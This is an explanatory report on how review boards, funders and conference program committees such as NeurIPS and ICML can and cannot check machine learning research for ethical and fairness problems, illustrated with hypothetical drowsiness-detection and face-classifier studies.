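# Institutional safeguards against unethical machine learning research: review boards, program committees and funders, and their gaps

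## What the safeguards are and when each one acts

In machine learning, programs derive their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks to do this, is behind most current systems that handle images and language. Machine learning research can harm people the way a badly run medical or psychological study can. It can also harm people who had nothing to do with the study, since a dataset or trained model may stay in use long after the researchers have moved on.

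Three kinds of institution can stop or change such a study on ethical grounds, though judging the social effects of machine learning is not the main job of any of them. The funder pays for the work and can attach conditions to the money. The review board is a committee at a university, hospital or company that must approve certain studies before they start. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and usually a research ethics committee (REC) elsewhere. The program committee, made up of reviewers, area chairs and program chairs, decides which papers a conference accepts.

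### From grant proposal to published paper

In a hypothetical but ordinary project, a university team wants to build a neural network that uses dashboard camera video of a driver's face to detect whether the driver is too tired to continue. The researchers plan to keep volunteers awake overnight and film them in a driving simulator, add several thousand clips of drivers' faces from public video sites, and publish the model.

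Funders act first, while the study is still a proposal. When a US federal agency would pay for research on people, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the agency to weigh the risks to those people, the protections for them, the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. The agency may then approve the proposal, refuse it, or negotiate a version that it can approve. The same regulations forbid anyone to spend federal money on research with human subjects until the project satisfies the federal rules for protecting them. A funding condition is an ethical requirement that researchers must meet before they receive grant money, and the funder enforces it by withholding the money. This matters a great deal to a university laboratory but doesn't affect a company that pays for its own research.

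The review board acts next, before the first volunteer sits down in the simulator. *IRB review of research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) gives a board authority to approve a study, require changes to it, or forbid it. Except under a faster procedure for some studies, approval requires a majority of the members present at a meeting, and at least one member present must be someone whose main concerns lie outside science. The board's sanction is the most direct of the three because a refusal prevents the overnight sessions. The power also continues after the first decision. The current online regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2026), have sections on suspending or ending a board's approval and on ending research support early.

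However, a board's authority covers only research on human subjects, roughly the living people with whom researchers interact or about whom they obtain identifiable private information. The volunteers in the simulator plainly qualify, but the strangers in the video clips may not. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, points out that many AI and data science projects escape ethics committees because they fall outside this definition.

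The program committee acts last, after the team submits a paper. By then the volunteers have gone home, the clips are on a server and the model works. The committee can reject the paper or require changes, but it cannot undo the volunteers' lost sleep, and it cannot always keep the results from circulating. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest AI conferences, lets authors post a public version, called a preprint, before any reviewer has seen the submission. The committee does control whether the work gets credit as a conference publication. According to the NeurIPS handbook for 2026, the program chairs may in extreme cases reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, and penalties for violations can include revoking a paper's published status and informing the authors' home institutions.

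*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares review boards, funders and the requirement NeurIPS introduced in 2020 that authors discuss the good and bad consequences of their work. Review boards act early, but they look mainly at the direct effects of the research on its subjects. Funders also act early and may ask about effects on society at large, but the wording of their forms tends to encourage applicants to describe benefits. The NeurIPS requirement covered future harms, but only after the research was complete. On this comparison, nobody routinely asks about wide-ranging harm while the answer could still change the study.

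The safeguards also depend on one another. NeurIPS tells authors whose work involves human participants to follow their own institutions' procedures, so the program committee relies largely on a board's earlier decision about the treatment of participants. If no board had jurisdiction, the committee has little to rely on. A company team that funds itself and downloads public data may not have to answer to an outside funder or a board. The conference is then the only one of the three bodies that can review the work, and only if the team wants to publish.

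### How a conference selects papers

In most sciences, researchers use conferences to discuss work that they will later publish in a journal. In computer science, conference papers tend to take priority over journal articles, especially in deep learning, as Parraga, More and colleagues (2022) observe in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*, a survey of 95 techniques for making neural networks less biased. A small sign of the conferences' prestige is the journal track that NeurIPS announced for 2026, where 88 papers already accepted by three journals are presented again to give them more visibility.

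Conferences review papers on a fixed schedule, while journals take submissions all year and can send a manuscript back for revision as often as their editors like. For NeurIPS 2026, full papers were due on 6 May, and under the conference's reviewing guidelines, reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to read them. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Reviewers grade each paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality and give it an overall score from 1 to 6.

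At NeurIPS, a reviewer who sees an ethical problem can flag the paper for a separate ethics review. Reviewers with ethical expertise carry out this review, which in 2026 took place mainly between 6 and 20 July. Their comments are advisory. NeurIPS states in its 2026 call for ethics reviewers that acceptance decisions are made only in the main reviewing process.

The authors saw their reviews on 22 July, together with a first assessment by the area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers. They had five days to write a response. They could answer objections and report new results but could not submit a revised paper. Authors, reviewers and area chairs then discussed the papers until 10 August. Area chairs settled their recommendations with more senior colleagues and the program chairs, and the authors heard the outcome on 24 September. The conference is in December.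 The process takes about twenty weeks from deadline to decision, and the main ethics review takes two of those weeks.

Most papers are rejected, including about three in four at NeurIPS in 2025. Authors may not have the same paper under review at two such venues at once, but after a rejection they can try another conference, and NeurIPS has its area chairs encourage authors whose papers look beyond rescue to submit a revised version elsewhere. This is sensible for a paper with a weak experiment, but it lets a paper with an ethical defect go to a new program committee that may not know about the earlier objections. NeurIPS, for instance, tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, and reviews of a rejected paper become public only if its authors choose. NeurIPS does list sharing violators' identities with sister conferences as a possible penalty, so a grave case could follow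 its authors. But in the rare instances where it has rejected papers for gross ethical violations, it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit, so even these rejections worked more like demands for changes than bans.

### Three kinds of ethical problem

The drowsiness study could hurt people in three quite different ways, and the NeurIPS code of ethics deals with them under separate headings.

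Review boards exist to foresee harm to participants. For example, a volunteer who has stayed up all night for an experiment might fall asleep at the wheel on the way home. The research team can reduce such risks by booking a taxi, shortening the session or having a doctor on call.

Research can harm people through data about them. For example, someone who once uploaded a video of a road trip can end up recognisable in a research dataset without their knowledge or consent, and without ever having met the researchers. If the researchers release the clips, other groups will copy them, and taking down the original will not remove those copies.

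Downstream harm falls on people outside the study through later use of its results, data or models. For example, a haulage firm might install the published model and suspend drivers based on its output. The researchers did not choose the firm and may never learn of it. Such harm is harder to predict than the risk to a tired volunteer travelling home, and people disagree about how much of it a researcher should be responsible for.

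Unfairness falls under both of the last two. It often starts in the data, when some groups supply too few examples or unrepresentative ones, and causes harm downstream, when someone uses the model. A board that asks only whether the volunteers are safe can correctly approve the simulator sessions without ever considering unfairness.

### What fairness means

Parraga and colleagues use a common definition in which a decision is fair if it shows no prejudice or favouritism towards a person or group because of inherent or acquired characteristics. In a working model, unfairness usually shows up as a difference in error rates between groups, which the standard way of reporting results can hide.

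Suppose the team tests its drowsiness detector on 600 drivers, 500 with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. The model correctly classifies 490 of the lighter-skinned drivers (98 percent) and 80 of the darker-skinned drivers (80 percent). That is 570 of 600 overall, so the paper reports an accuracy of 95 percent. The figure is correct but nearly useless to a darker-skinned driver, for whom the model is wrong ten times as often as for a lighter-skinned one.

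Parraga and colleagues warn that raising overall accuracy may not narrow the gap between groups. If further tuning brings the model to 495 correct answers in the larger group and 78 in the smaller, overall accuracy rises to 95.5 percent, but the gap widens from 18 percentage points to 21.

A fairness limitation is a known or suspected way in which a dataset, model or evaluation serves some groups of people worse than others. The team in the example could disclose theirs in one sentence that gives the two figures separately. Finding it is harder, because the team must know which group each driver belongs to, and clips from a public website do not include that information. To collect it, the team would have to record sensitive facts about strangers, which is itself a data problem.

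There is also no single agreed measure of fairness. Parraga and colleagues give the example of a university with 30 places and 100 applicants. Seventy applicants are from a privileged group, and 40 of them have the grades for admission. The other 30 are from a marginalised group, and 12 of them have the grades. Suppose a model admits only qualified applicants. If it admits 21 from the privileged group and 9 from the marginalised one, it accepts 30 percent of each group, which satisfies a criterion called demographic parity. But it accepts 75 percent of the qualified applicants from the marginalised group and only 53 percent of those from the privileged group. If it admits 23 and 7 instead, it accepts about 58 percent of the qualified applicants in both groups, which satisfies a different criterion, equality of opportunity. It then accepts 33 percent of the privileged group overall and 23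 percent of the marginalised one, and any past injustice that lowered the marginalised group's grades also lowers its admission rate. Anyone writing a rule on fairness has to decide which of these measures authors should report, or let them choose.

### The claim of 2022

In a short passage on research documentation, Parraga and colleagues acknowledge that the academic community can prevent unethical research through review boards, program committees and funding bodies. But they say that mainstream deep learning conferences have "few implemented protocols concerning fair research" and that deep learning papers often don't discuss such limitations. They conclude that it is up to conference organisers to act, because the field puts conferences ahead of journals.

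That account is plausible and comes from researchers who know the literature, but it is an assertion, with no count of conferences or papers in the passage to support it. The wording also comes from a 2022 preprint, and conferences revise their rules every year. Parraga, Móre and colleagues (2025) have since published the survey in a journal as *Fairness in Deep Learning*.

The survey uses "protocol" loosely enough to include the impact statement that NeurIPS required in 2020, in which authors discussed the possible good and bad effects of their work on society but did not have to mention differences between groups. A stricter definition makes the claim easier to test. Under it, a fairness protocol is a rule that requires authors to measure or report something specific about fairness, with a consequence if they do not. A request to "consider" bias, such as the one in the NeurIPS code of ethics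 for 2026, does not qualify. The stricter definition makes the first half of the claim easier to support, since fewer rules meet it. It does not affect the second half, because authors can disclose a fairness limitation without being required to, or omit one when a rule is not enforced. The evidence on both halves comes from written rules, contested cases, conference records, a trial, content analyses of papers, and interviews.

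## What review boards are allowed to examine

A US review board's remit comes from the Common Rule, a set of regulations on human-subject research that federal agencies adopted jointly in 1991 and last overhauled in 2018. Before the board can judge a project on its merits, someone has to establish whether the rule applies to it, whether it is research, whether it has human subjects, and whether it is exempt. Even then, the rule limits which harms the board may consider.

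### The tests in order

Whether the Common Rule applies to a study depends mainly on who funds it. As published in the eCFR, the rule covers human-subject research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An institution that receives federal money for such research must promise in writing to follow the rule. Before a non-exempt study begins, the institution must also certify that a review board has approved it. Many universities hold all their researchers to the same standards regardless of funding, but the rule does not require them to.

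In 1979 the department now called Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to require review board approval for studies it did not fund, at any institution that received its money for human-subject research. Nearly 100 commenters addressed this proposal, and most objected. Some saw it as an intrusion on academic freedom, and some argued that requiring scholars to get permission in advance would violate the First Amendment. The department's lawyers also found no clear mandate for the extension in the statute, so HHS (1981) left it out of the final rule.

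The project must also be research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Journalism and oral history about particular people do not count, nor do some public health, criminal justice and national security activities. A team that plans a conference paper is almost always doing research in this sense, but a firm that measures its product's errors only to fix them arguably is not.

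Many machine learning projects fail the third test, that the research must involve human subjects, and so fall outside review. A team has human subjects if it deals with people directly, or if it obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about living people. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. It is also private if someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily find out, whose it is. The definition was the same in 1981 and 1991, according to a National Academies comparison of the texts, and the 2018 revision kept its two branches. The revision also requires agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least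 every four years, and to consider whether new analytic techniques can make anonymous data identifiable.

Then come the exemptions. The regulations of 1974 had none. The 1981 rule exempted most surveys, interviews, observation of public behaviour and studies of existing records, partly to free boards for riskier work. There are now eight categories, and three of them matter here:

- surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour, if the researcher records no identities or if disclosure would not harm anyone;
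- brief, harmless behavioural tasks with adults who agree to them, such as playing an online game;
- secondary use of identifiable private information that is publicly available, or that the researcher records without identities.

A sensitive survey that keeps respondents' names can still qualify for exemption, but a board must first do a limited review of privacy and confidentiality.

To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. It must also be satisfied that the study selects subjects equitably and handles consent and privacy properly.

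### The clause on long-range effects

Under 46.111(a)(2), the paragraph on weighing risks, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks within its responsibility. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example.

The idea came from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress created in 1974 to recommend rules for such research. When HHS asked for public comment, a few respondents found the clause unclear and wanted it deleted, and a few supported it. HHS kept it with little explanation, advising boards to consider only what might result from the conduct of the research. Its motive is easier to guess from the comments on neighbouring provisions. Researchers complained that boards lacked the expertise to judge scientific merit and that such powers could stifle innovative work. One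 commenter thought boards would never agree on the value judgement needed to weigh risks against the value of knowledge. HHS gave way in part, withdrawing a requirement that boards judge whether a study's methods suited its aims. Keeping boards from considering the political consequences of research fits the same pattern, since a board that counted policy effects as a risk could block a study of welfare or policing because it disliked what politicians might do with the findings.

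A board therefore has to weigh the importance of the knowledge, including its value to society, but is not allowed to weigh the possible losses to society. In the drowsiness study from the previous section, a board would count the possibility of fewer crashes in favour of approval but could not count the risk of firms wrongly suspending drivers against it.

### A face classifier goes through the tests

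Suppose a university team with a federal grant downloads 200,000 photographs of faces from public web pages and trains a network to label each face by gender and approximate age. The classifier gets the gender wrong for 1 in 100 lighter-skinned men but 1 in 5 darker-skinned women, largely because the pages contained few pictures of such women.

The grant brings the project under the Common Rule, and the project is plainly research. That leaves the third test, whether it involves human subjects. The team has no contact with the 200,000 people whose faces it uses, and a picture that someone has put on a public page is not ordinarily private information. The faces may well be recognisable, but that matters only if the information is also private. On this reading, the project has no human subjects and falls outside the board's remit.

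A cautious board might disagree about some of the pictures, such as those a third party posted without asking. The study would then probably be exempt at the fourth test, under the exemption for publicly available information.

If the team instead gets its photographs from a dating company, with names attached and on confidential terms, the data are private and identifiable. No exemption obviously applies, so the board reviews the study in full. It can ask whether the company's customers consented, who can open the files and what would happen if they leaked. It still has no reason to ask about the error rates. A woman whom a shop's camera misclassifies two years later is not a subject of the study, and the harm to her comes from an application of its results, which the clause on long-range effects excludes from the board's review.

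The requirement of equitable selection does not give a board a way to address the shortage of darker-skinned women in the classifier's data, because it was written to protect groups from bearing too much of the risk of research. HHS explained in 1981 that its purpose was to make researchers justify drawing heavily on hospital patients, people in institutions, minorities or the poor. In the original version of the project, the women in the photographs are also not research subjects, so the requirement does not cover their selection.

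Perversely, researchers are more likely to have to deal with a review board when they measure the unfairness than when they cause it. A team that wanted to measure the gap properly might ask volunteers to send in photographs and report their own ethnicity. Because the team would be interacting with living people, the volunteers would be human subjects, and the team would at least have to establish whether an exemption applies.

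### Crowd workers

Machine learning teams often pay people through online platforms to label pictures or rate text. Although the team interacts with these crowd workers, they are human subjects only if it obtains information about them. A worker who marks the eyes in a photograph is giving information about the photograph. If the team then compares the answers of older and younger workers, it is studying the workers. Much labelling falls in between. A worker who rates a comment as offensive is describing both the comment and their own sensibilities, and the team may decide only later which to study.

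Workers who count as subjects may come under the exemption for surveys or the one for harmless tasks. Those who don't count can still be harmed, for example by sorting violent images for days. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a document from HHS's advisory committee, uses the term "non-subjects" for living people whom a study exposes to risk although they fall outside the legal definition of a subject, including research team members. The term fits many crowd workers. The Common Rule requires prompt reports of unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others", but its criteria for approving a study mention only risks to subjects.

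### Company boards

A company that pays for its own research is outside the Common Rule unless a federal agency regulates the work on some other ground. Some companies, including Microsoft Research, run review boards anyway. In principle, a voluntary board can consider more than a university's can, because federal law doesn't stop a company from telling its board to consider downstream harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) found that many company laboratories had more resources for review than universities did and had experimented with assessing wider effects on society.

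Voluntary company boards are weak on independence because the company decides how much to protect them from being overruled, and outsiders can seldom tell how much protection they have. Under the Common Rule, by contrast, university officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not approved. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, many private-sector committees publish neither their procedures nor their decisions, and they bind outside experts with strict non-disclosure agreements, mainly to protect trade secrets. In some extreme cases, this secrecy made research partners suspicious of the whole process. It also makes it hard to tell whether company boards have ever changed a study on grounds of fairness.

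### Britain and the European Union

British committees developed in the National Health Service from about 1966, and most of those at universities date from after 2000. The Health Research Authority regulates the health committees, of which the NHS runs 85, but its guidance does not cover other academic fields. In those fields, universities and funders set the rules, including the Economic and Social Research Council, whose requirements also depend on a contested definition of human-subject research. A British university therefore decides much of what its committee may examine. The committee could consider the face classifier's error rates without a change in the law, though the Ada Lovelace Institute found that committees traditionally look only at how researchers treat their participants.

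Data protection law matters more in the European Union than in the US. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018 and retained in British law, covers personal data whether or not they are public. Photographs excluded by the third US test would therefore raise legal questions in the EU and Britain, though mostly about privacy and lawful use. In *Ethics Review of AI research*, Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025) repeat a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute that committees which rely on data law risk reducing AI ethics to data governance. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not directly cover scientific research, and its duties fall mainly on those who develop and use AI systems.

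### Expertise and workload

Even within their remit, committees have trouble assessing machine learning research. The Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the literature, held workshops in 2021 with 42 members of public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. It concluded that many committees lacked the training to assess AI projects and the time to read applications properly. Members are often unpaid volunteers. The principles they apply come from medicine and assume that a doctor or researcher deals directly with a patient or participant, so they are a poor guide to consent when a team downloads other people's data. Committees usually judge a project once, before it starts, but problems such as bias may become visible only when there is a model to test. The institute points to controversial studies that passed review at universities and in companies.

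The University of Oxford reached some of the same conclusions about itself. Its central ethics committee, which sets policy and leaves individual applications to subcommittees, began reviewing its procedures for AI research in 2023. In March 2024 it held a half-day workshop for researchers and committee members, which Kerasidou and colleagues describe. The participants generally agreed that AI needed no new ethical framework, since the established principles and review process still applied. They worried more about speed, because the best technique for a study can change between approval and the start of work, and the team may then use a different method from the one the committee approved.

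Oxford sends low-risk projects to a small group and high-risk ones to the full committee. Some participants also worried about too much scrutiny, because committees might treat every project that mentioned AI as high-risk. A full review makes sense for a model that diagnoses patients, but probably not for one that helps turn research findings into artworks.

The workshop produced seven recommendations. By publication, Oxford was setting up a specialist advisory panel and a register of AI studies, and was monitoring applications to see whether a "rolling review" would suit projects that change along the way. It was also considering training for committee members. The workshop made much less progress on wider effects. For instance, participants raised AI research's energy use but had no guidance on how a committee should compare the energy used by a cancer project with that used by an art project.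 Kerasidou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily turn such points, or the assessment of effects on society, into recommendations.

Both accounts rest on the views of people who run or use the system, and the Oxford workshop drew on a network concerned with AI in health. Neither measured how often committees miss a problem. Still, it is telling that a well-resourced university trying to reform its ethics review for AI could find practical steps on expertise and speed but not on scope.

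### Changes in the United States since 2025

Federal capacity to advise boards has shrunk. HHS terminated the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections on 31 March 2025, according to the department's *SACHRP Committee* page. Since 2003, this panel of volunteer experts had advised on how boards should apply the rules to new kinds of research. Its recent work included guidance on AI in human-subject research, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). HHS disbanded 77 advisory boards in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, compared with two in the 2024 fiscal year, according to a *Nature* analysis reported in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

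The HHS office that oversees the boards also lost staff. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the cuts, says the office had about 10 staff after the spring of 2025, compared with about 40 when fully staffed. It also says the office carried out few inspections and issued little formal guidance even before then.

The Common Rule itself may also change. In September 2026, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) described an entry in the government's regulatory agenda for a forthcoming HHS rule that would loosen the Common Rule, including its provisions on undue influence over vulnerable subjects. *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026), from an activist newsletter, adds that the plan would create more exceptions to board review. Opponents of the plan wrote both pieces, and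 the details may differ in a formal proposal. If the accounts are broadly right, American boards will soon have a narrower remit.

### The dispute over a wider remit

People who want boards to consider long-range effects point out that boards review research early and that research in this field reaches the public quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the first research on generating images from text, in 2020 and 2021, was followed by commercial products in less than a year. Effects described as "long-range" may therefore arrive before the grant runs out.

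The wording of the clause also leaves a little room. It concerns the application of knowledge, and a trained model is a working tool as well as a piece of knowledge. Putting a model online for anyone to download is the researchers' own act, and a bold board might treat it as part of conducting the research. Adopting that reading without federal guidance would be risky, and the committee best placed to recommend such guidance no longer exists.

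The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that review boards ask applicants to state their project's possible effects on society, and that they review high-risk projects more than once, for example when the team collects its data and again before it publishes.

The oldest objection is academic freedom. A committee that can refuse a study because of what others might do with it can also refuse one because it dislikes the likely findings. This is a serious argument against letting boards veto studies over downstream harm, but a much weaker one against requiring researchers to report error rates for different groups, which doesn't stop them from publishing any of their findings.

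Defenders of the narrow remit also doubt that boards can foresee such harm, and advocates of reform largely agree. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that bias and misuse are hard for a single committee to predict, and that committees often lack the capacity to follow research after they approve it. That seems right for many harms. A university committee is unlikely to guess which firm will buy a model or how the firm will use it. But the team can measure the face classifier's unfairness by counting the errors for each group in its own test photographs, provided it knows which group each face belongs to. A board would only have to ask for the count. The figures would not exist when the board first approved the study, which is a good reason for a second review.

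Delay is the hardest objection to answer. Deleting the clause on long-range effects would not bring the classifier trained on web photographs under review, because the third or fourth test already excludes it. To cover it, regulators would also have to count public data about people as a ground for review and narrow the exemption for such data. Every team that downloaded a standard set of faces would then need at least a brief review by a committee of busy volunteers. The volume would be large. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that one preprint server received 5,487 AI papers in 2015 and more than 34,000 in 2020. Without more money and staff, boards would either delay a great deal of harmless work or approve it unread.

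For this reason, it may be better for another body to assess wider effects. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that committees at funding bodies and data banks could be more suitable, and Stanford University has tried a version of this by making grant money subject to review by a separate panel.

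## What conference rules ask about ethics and fairness

Review boards in the United States may not weigh the harm that could follow when other people apply a study's results. In 2018 a group of computer scientists from the Future of Computing Academy, part of a professional society called the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), proposed in a blog post that peer reviewers ask about that harm. The group later reissued the post as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They complained that computing researchers wrote about the benefits of their work and left out the damage, as if doctors reported what a treatment cured but never its side effects.

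### From a proposal to a code of ethics

Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals discuss all "reasonable" effects, bad as well as good, and support the discussion with references. As a starting point, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage, and that reviewers reject papers that ignored it. In one of their hypothetical examples, a paper that predicts illness from people's behaviour on social media would have to discuss privacy, security and discrimination rigorously to be accepted.

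Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should publish even work that authors and reviewers agreed would do more harm than good, but that researchers who kept choosing such projects should find it harder to get jobs and promotions. They were stricter about grants because they saw no reason for taxpayers to fund research that would hurt them.

They expected authors to object that nobody can predict how others will use a technology. They replied that papers make such predictions all the time, but only favourable ones, and that many harms are easy to foresee. For instance, it was obvious years in advance that driverless vehicles could put drivers out of work. They also expected some authors to paste in stock phrases, and thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

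NeurIPS adopted the idea in 2020 but left out the sanction. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include an impact statement covering positive and negative outcomes. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) recommended the work of Hecht and colleagues but said that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Those submitting very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

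A tougher provision in the same call for papers explicitly allowed NeurIPS to reject a submission, whatever its scientific quality, for "methods, applications, or data that create or reinforce unfair bias". NeurIPS did not define unfair bias or ask authors to measure it. The clause appears in neither the 2023 code of ethics nor the 2026 handbook, which rely instead on a general power to reject papers on ethical grounds.

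Ethics reviewers have less power than the first announcements suggested. In February 2020, NeurIPS planned to accept a flagged paper only if reviewers with expertise in ethics assessed it positively, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). A year later, the program chairs said that ethics reviewers had no authority to reject papers, and NeurIPS has kept to that since. The change left some confusion. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that people were still asking whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper, two years after NeurIPS had said they could.

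In 2021 a paper checklist replaced the compulsory impact statement. Program chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "n/a" to questions such as whether they had described the limitations of their work. The chairs listed unfairness among the harms authors might discuss, along with disinformation, surveillance and the environmental impact of training large models. A "no" was acceptable in some cases and was not grounds for rejection.

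Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impacts, but authors could still use it for another experiment. The chairs wanted to place a "minimal burden" on authors, and the volume of submissions gave them a practical reason to keep the system light. NeurIPS had received more than 9,400 full papers in 2020, and submissions had been growing by about 40 percent a year.

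NeurIPS's wording on bias became weaker as its rules became more formal. The NeurIPS (2021) ethics guidelines asked authors to comment on whether their data might encode or worsen bias against people on grounds such as gender, race or sexuality. NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) presented the code as the result of several years' work and as an initial version that would change. The code's provision on bias lists much the same characteristics, but under it authors "should consider" suspected biases and inspect their models and data for them, which they can do without writing anything about bias.

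### Prohibitions, duties and requests in the 2026 handbook

The NeurIPS 2026 handbook includes the code of ethics. The code's introduction refers to practices that authors "must" adopt, but most of its provisions use "should", and they vary widely in how strict they are.

Few of the rules are outright prohibitions. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Two other provisions read like prohibitions but use "should": authors should stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them, and nobody should use surveillance to predict gender, race, sexuality or other protected characteristics.

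Authors' firmest duties are to pay crowd workers at least the local minimum wage, follow their own institution's procedures for research with human participants, and respect the licences of the datasets they use. They must also complete the paper checklist. According to NeurIPS's *Paper information checklist*, a paper without one faces desk rejection, meaning rejection without review. These duties are fairly easy to check because each involves a wage law, a licence or a form.

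For most social effects, authors only have to think about possible harms, including whether people could use their technology to injure someone, whether it could open security holes, and whether the research will harm the environment.

The fairness provisions mostly fall into this weakest group. They include the provision on bias and one on discrimination, under which researchers should consider whether their technology could exclude people or affect their access to services such as healthcare, education or credit. The provision on representative data goes further, because under it authors "should assess and communicate" how well their datasets represent the intended population, and should support any claim of diversity with evidence. The code does not require authors to measure how well a model works for different groups.

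Authors should also disclose the "known or anticipated" consequences of their research, so an author who never checks for a gap between groups has none to report. The code only tells authors to check for biases that they already suspect.

The provision on representative data is the closest thing in the code to a fairness protocol, since it calls for a specific disclosure and NeurIPS can reject papers that violate the code. I would still not count it as one, because authors choose the intended population and how to describe the data's match to it, and no particular consequence follows if they say nothing.

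The review form gives reviewers more power than the code does. A paper must have "no unaddressed ethical considerations" to earn either of the top two scores, and a reviewer can give the lowest score to a paper that has some. The form also lists "discrimination, bias, and unfairness" and "data quality and representativeness" among the major concerns for which a reviewer can request an ethics review. According to NeurIPS, such a request signals a problem that would justify rejection if the ethics reviewers confirmed it. A program committee can thus reject a paper for unfairness, but it has no standard for how much unfairness warrants rejection.

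Reviewers can take clear ethical problems straight to the area chair without an ethics review. The handbook gives two examples, a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal and a paper that fails to discuss dual use, meaning the harmful uses of a method with legitimate purposes. It does not list failing to report results by group as an example.

The handbook is stricter about violations than NeurIPS's stand-alone version of the code, which mentions only the right to reject a paper. NeurIPS now also reserves the right to investigate at any time, even after publication, and lists penalties. One penalty is informing the home institutions of the "colluding parties", a phrase apparently copied from the rule against authors and reviewers who secretly arrange favourable reviews. The wording suggests that NeurIPS did not write the penalties with problems such as biased datasets in mind.

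The rules have varied on who can reject a paper on ethical grounds. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* left the decision to the area chairs, on the recommendation of ethics reviewers, while the 2026 handbook gives it to the program chairs.

### The track for datasets

NeurIPS has a separate Evaluations and Datasets track, which would be a natural place for a fairness protocol because gaps between groups often start in the data. The protocol could take the form of responsible-AI metadata, a machine-readable record attached to a dataset. The record describes, for example, how the dataset's creators collected it and what biases they know of.

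The track's extended reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) do not mention such metadata, so they give reviewers no reason to look for it. Requiring the metadata would not be enough to create a fairness protocol. Authors would also have to report specific information on the form, such as the number of people from each group, and the chairs would have to reject datasets that lacked it. In the main track, NeurIPS only encourages authors to follow general metadata standards.

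The guidelines affect where authors disclose problems. A limitations section counts towards the nine-page limit, but authors may put broader impacts and ethical considerations in an appendix. A fairness limitation could reasonably go in either place, so authors who are short of space have a good reason to put it in the appendix, which reviewers don't have to read.

### The face classifier at NeurIPS

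The university team that trained a face classifier on 200,000 photographs from public web pages would get more questions at NeurIPS than from its review board. The conference's rule on human participants doesn't apply, since the team never dealt with the people in the photographs, but its rules on data cover public datasets. Under those rules, the team should have asked the people for explicit consent or should explain why it could not. A sentence about the difficulty of contacting so many strangers might well be enough.

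The rule on surveillance could cause more trouble. If a reviewer regards photographs collected in bulk from the web as surveillance, the team is using surveillance to predict gender, which is against the code. This objection would apply even if the classifier never made a mistake.

Suppose a team's classifier gets the gender wrong for 1 in 5 darker-skinned women and about 1 in 100 other people. The team tests it on 10,000 faces, including those of 300 darker-skinned women. It makes 60 mistakes on those women and 97 on the other 9,700 people, so the team can report an overall accuracy of 98.4 percent. The team should also say how well its photographs represent the intended population. If it defines that population as people who appear on public web pages, it can truthfully claim a good match, because darker-skinned women are scarce both on those pages and in its photographs.

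Much then depends on the reviewers. A reviewer who knows about such gaps can ask for error rates by group, and the team can supply them in its response. A reviewer can also flag the paper for ethics review, and the ethics reviewer might recommend that the team publish the breakdown and warn users about the gap. If nobody asks, the paper can be accepted with the 98.4 percent figure and no breakdown.

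NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, but a team that volunteers the figures still risks having an unsympathetic reviewer mark the paper down for a gap of 19 percentage points.

### Rules at other conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) introduced a compulsory impact statement after NeurIPS dropped its own. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, a post by Jessica on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes the rule from early 2024. The statement had to appear in a separate section outside the page limit. Authors with little to say could use a sentence supplied by ICML to state that their work had many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here", but ICML warned them that the statement would be visible if someone later flagged the paper.

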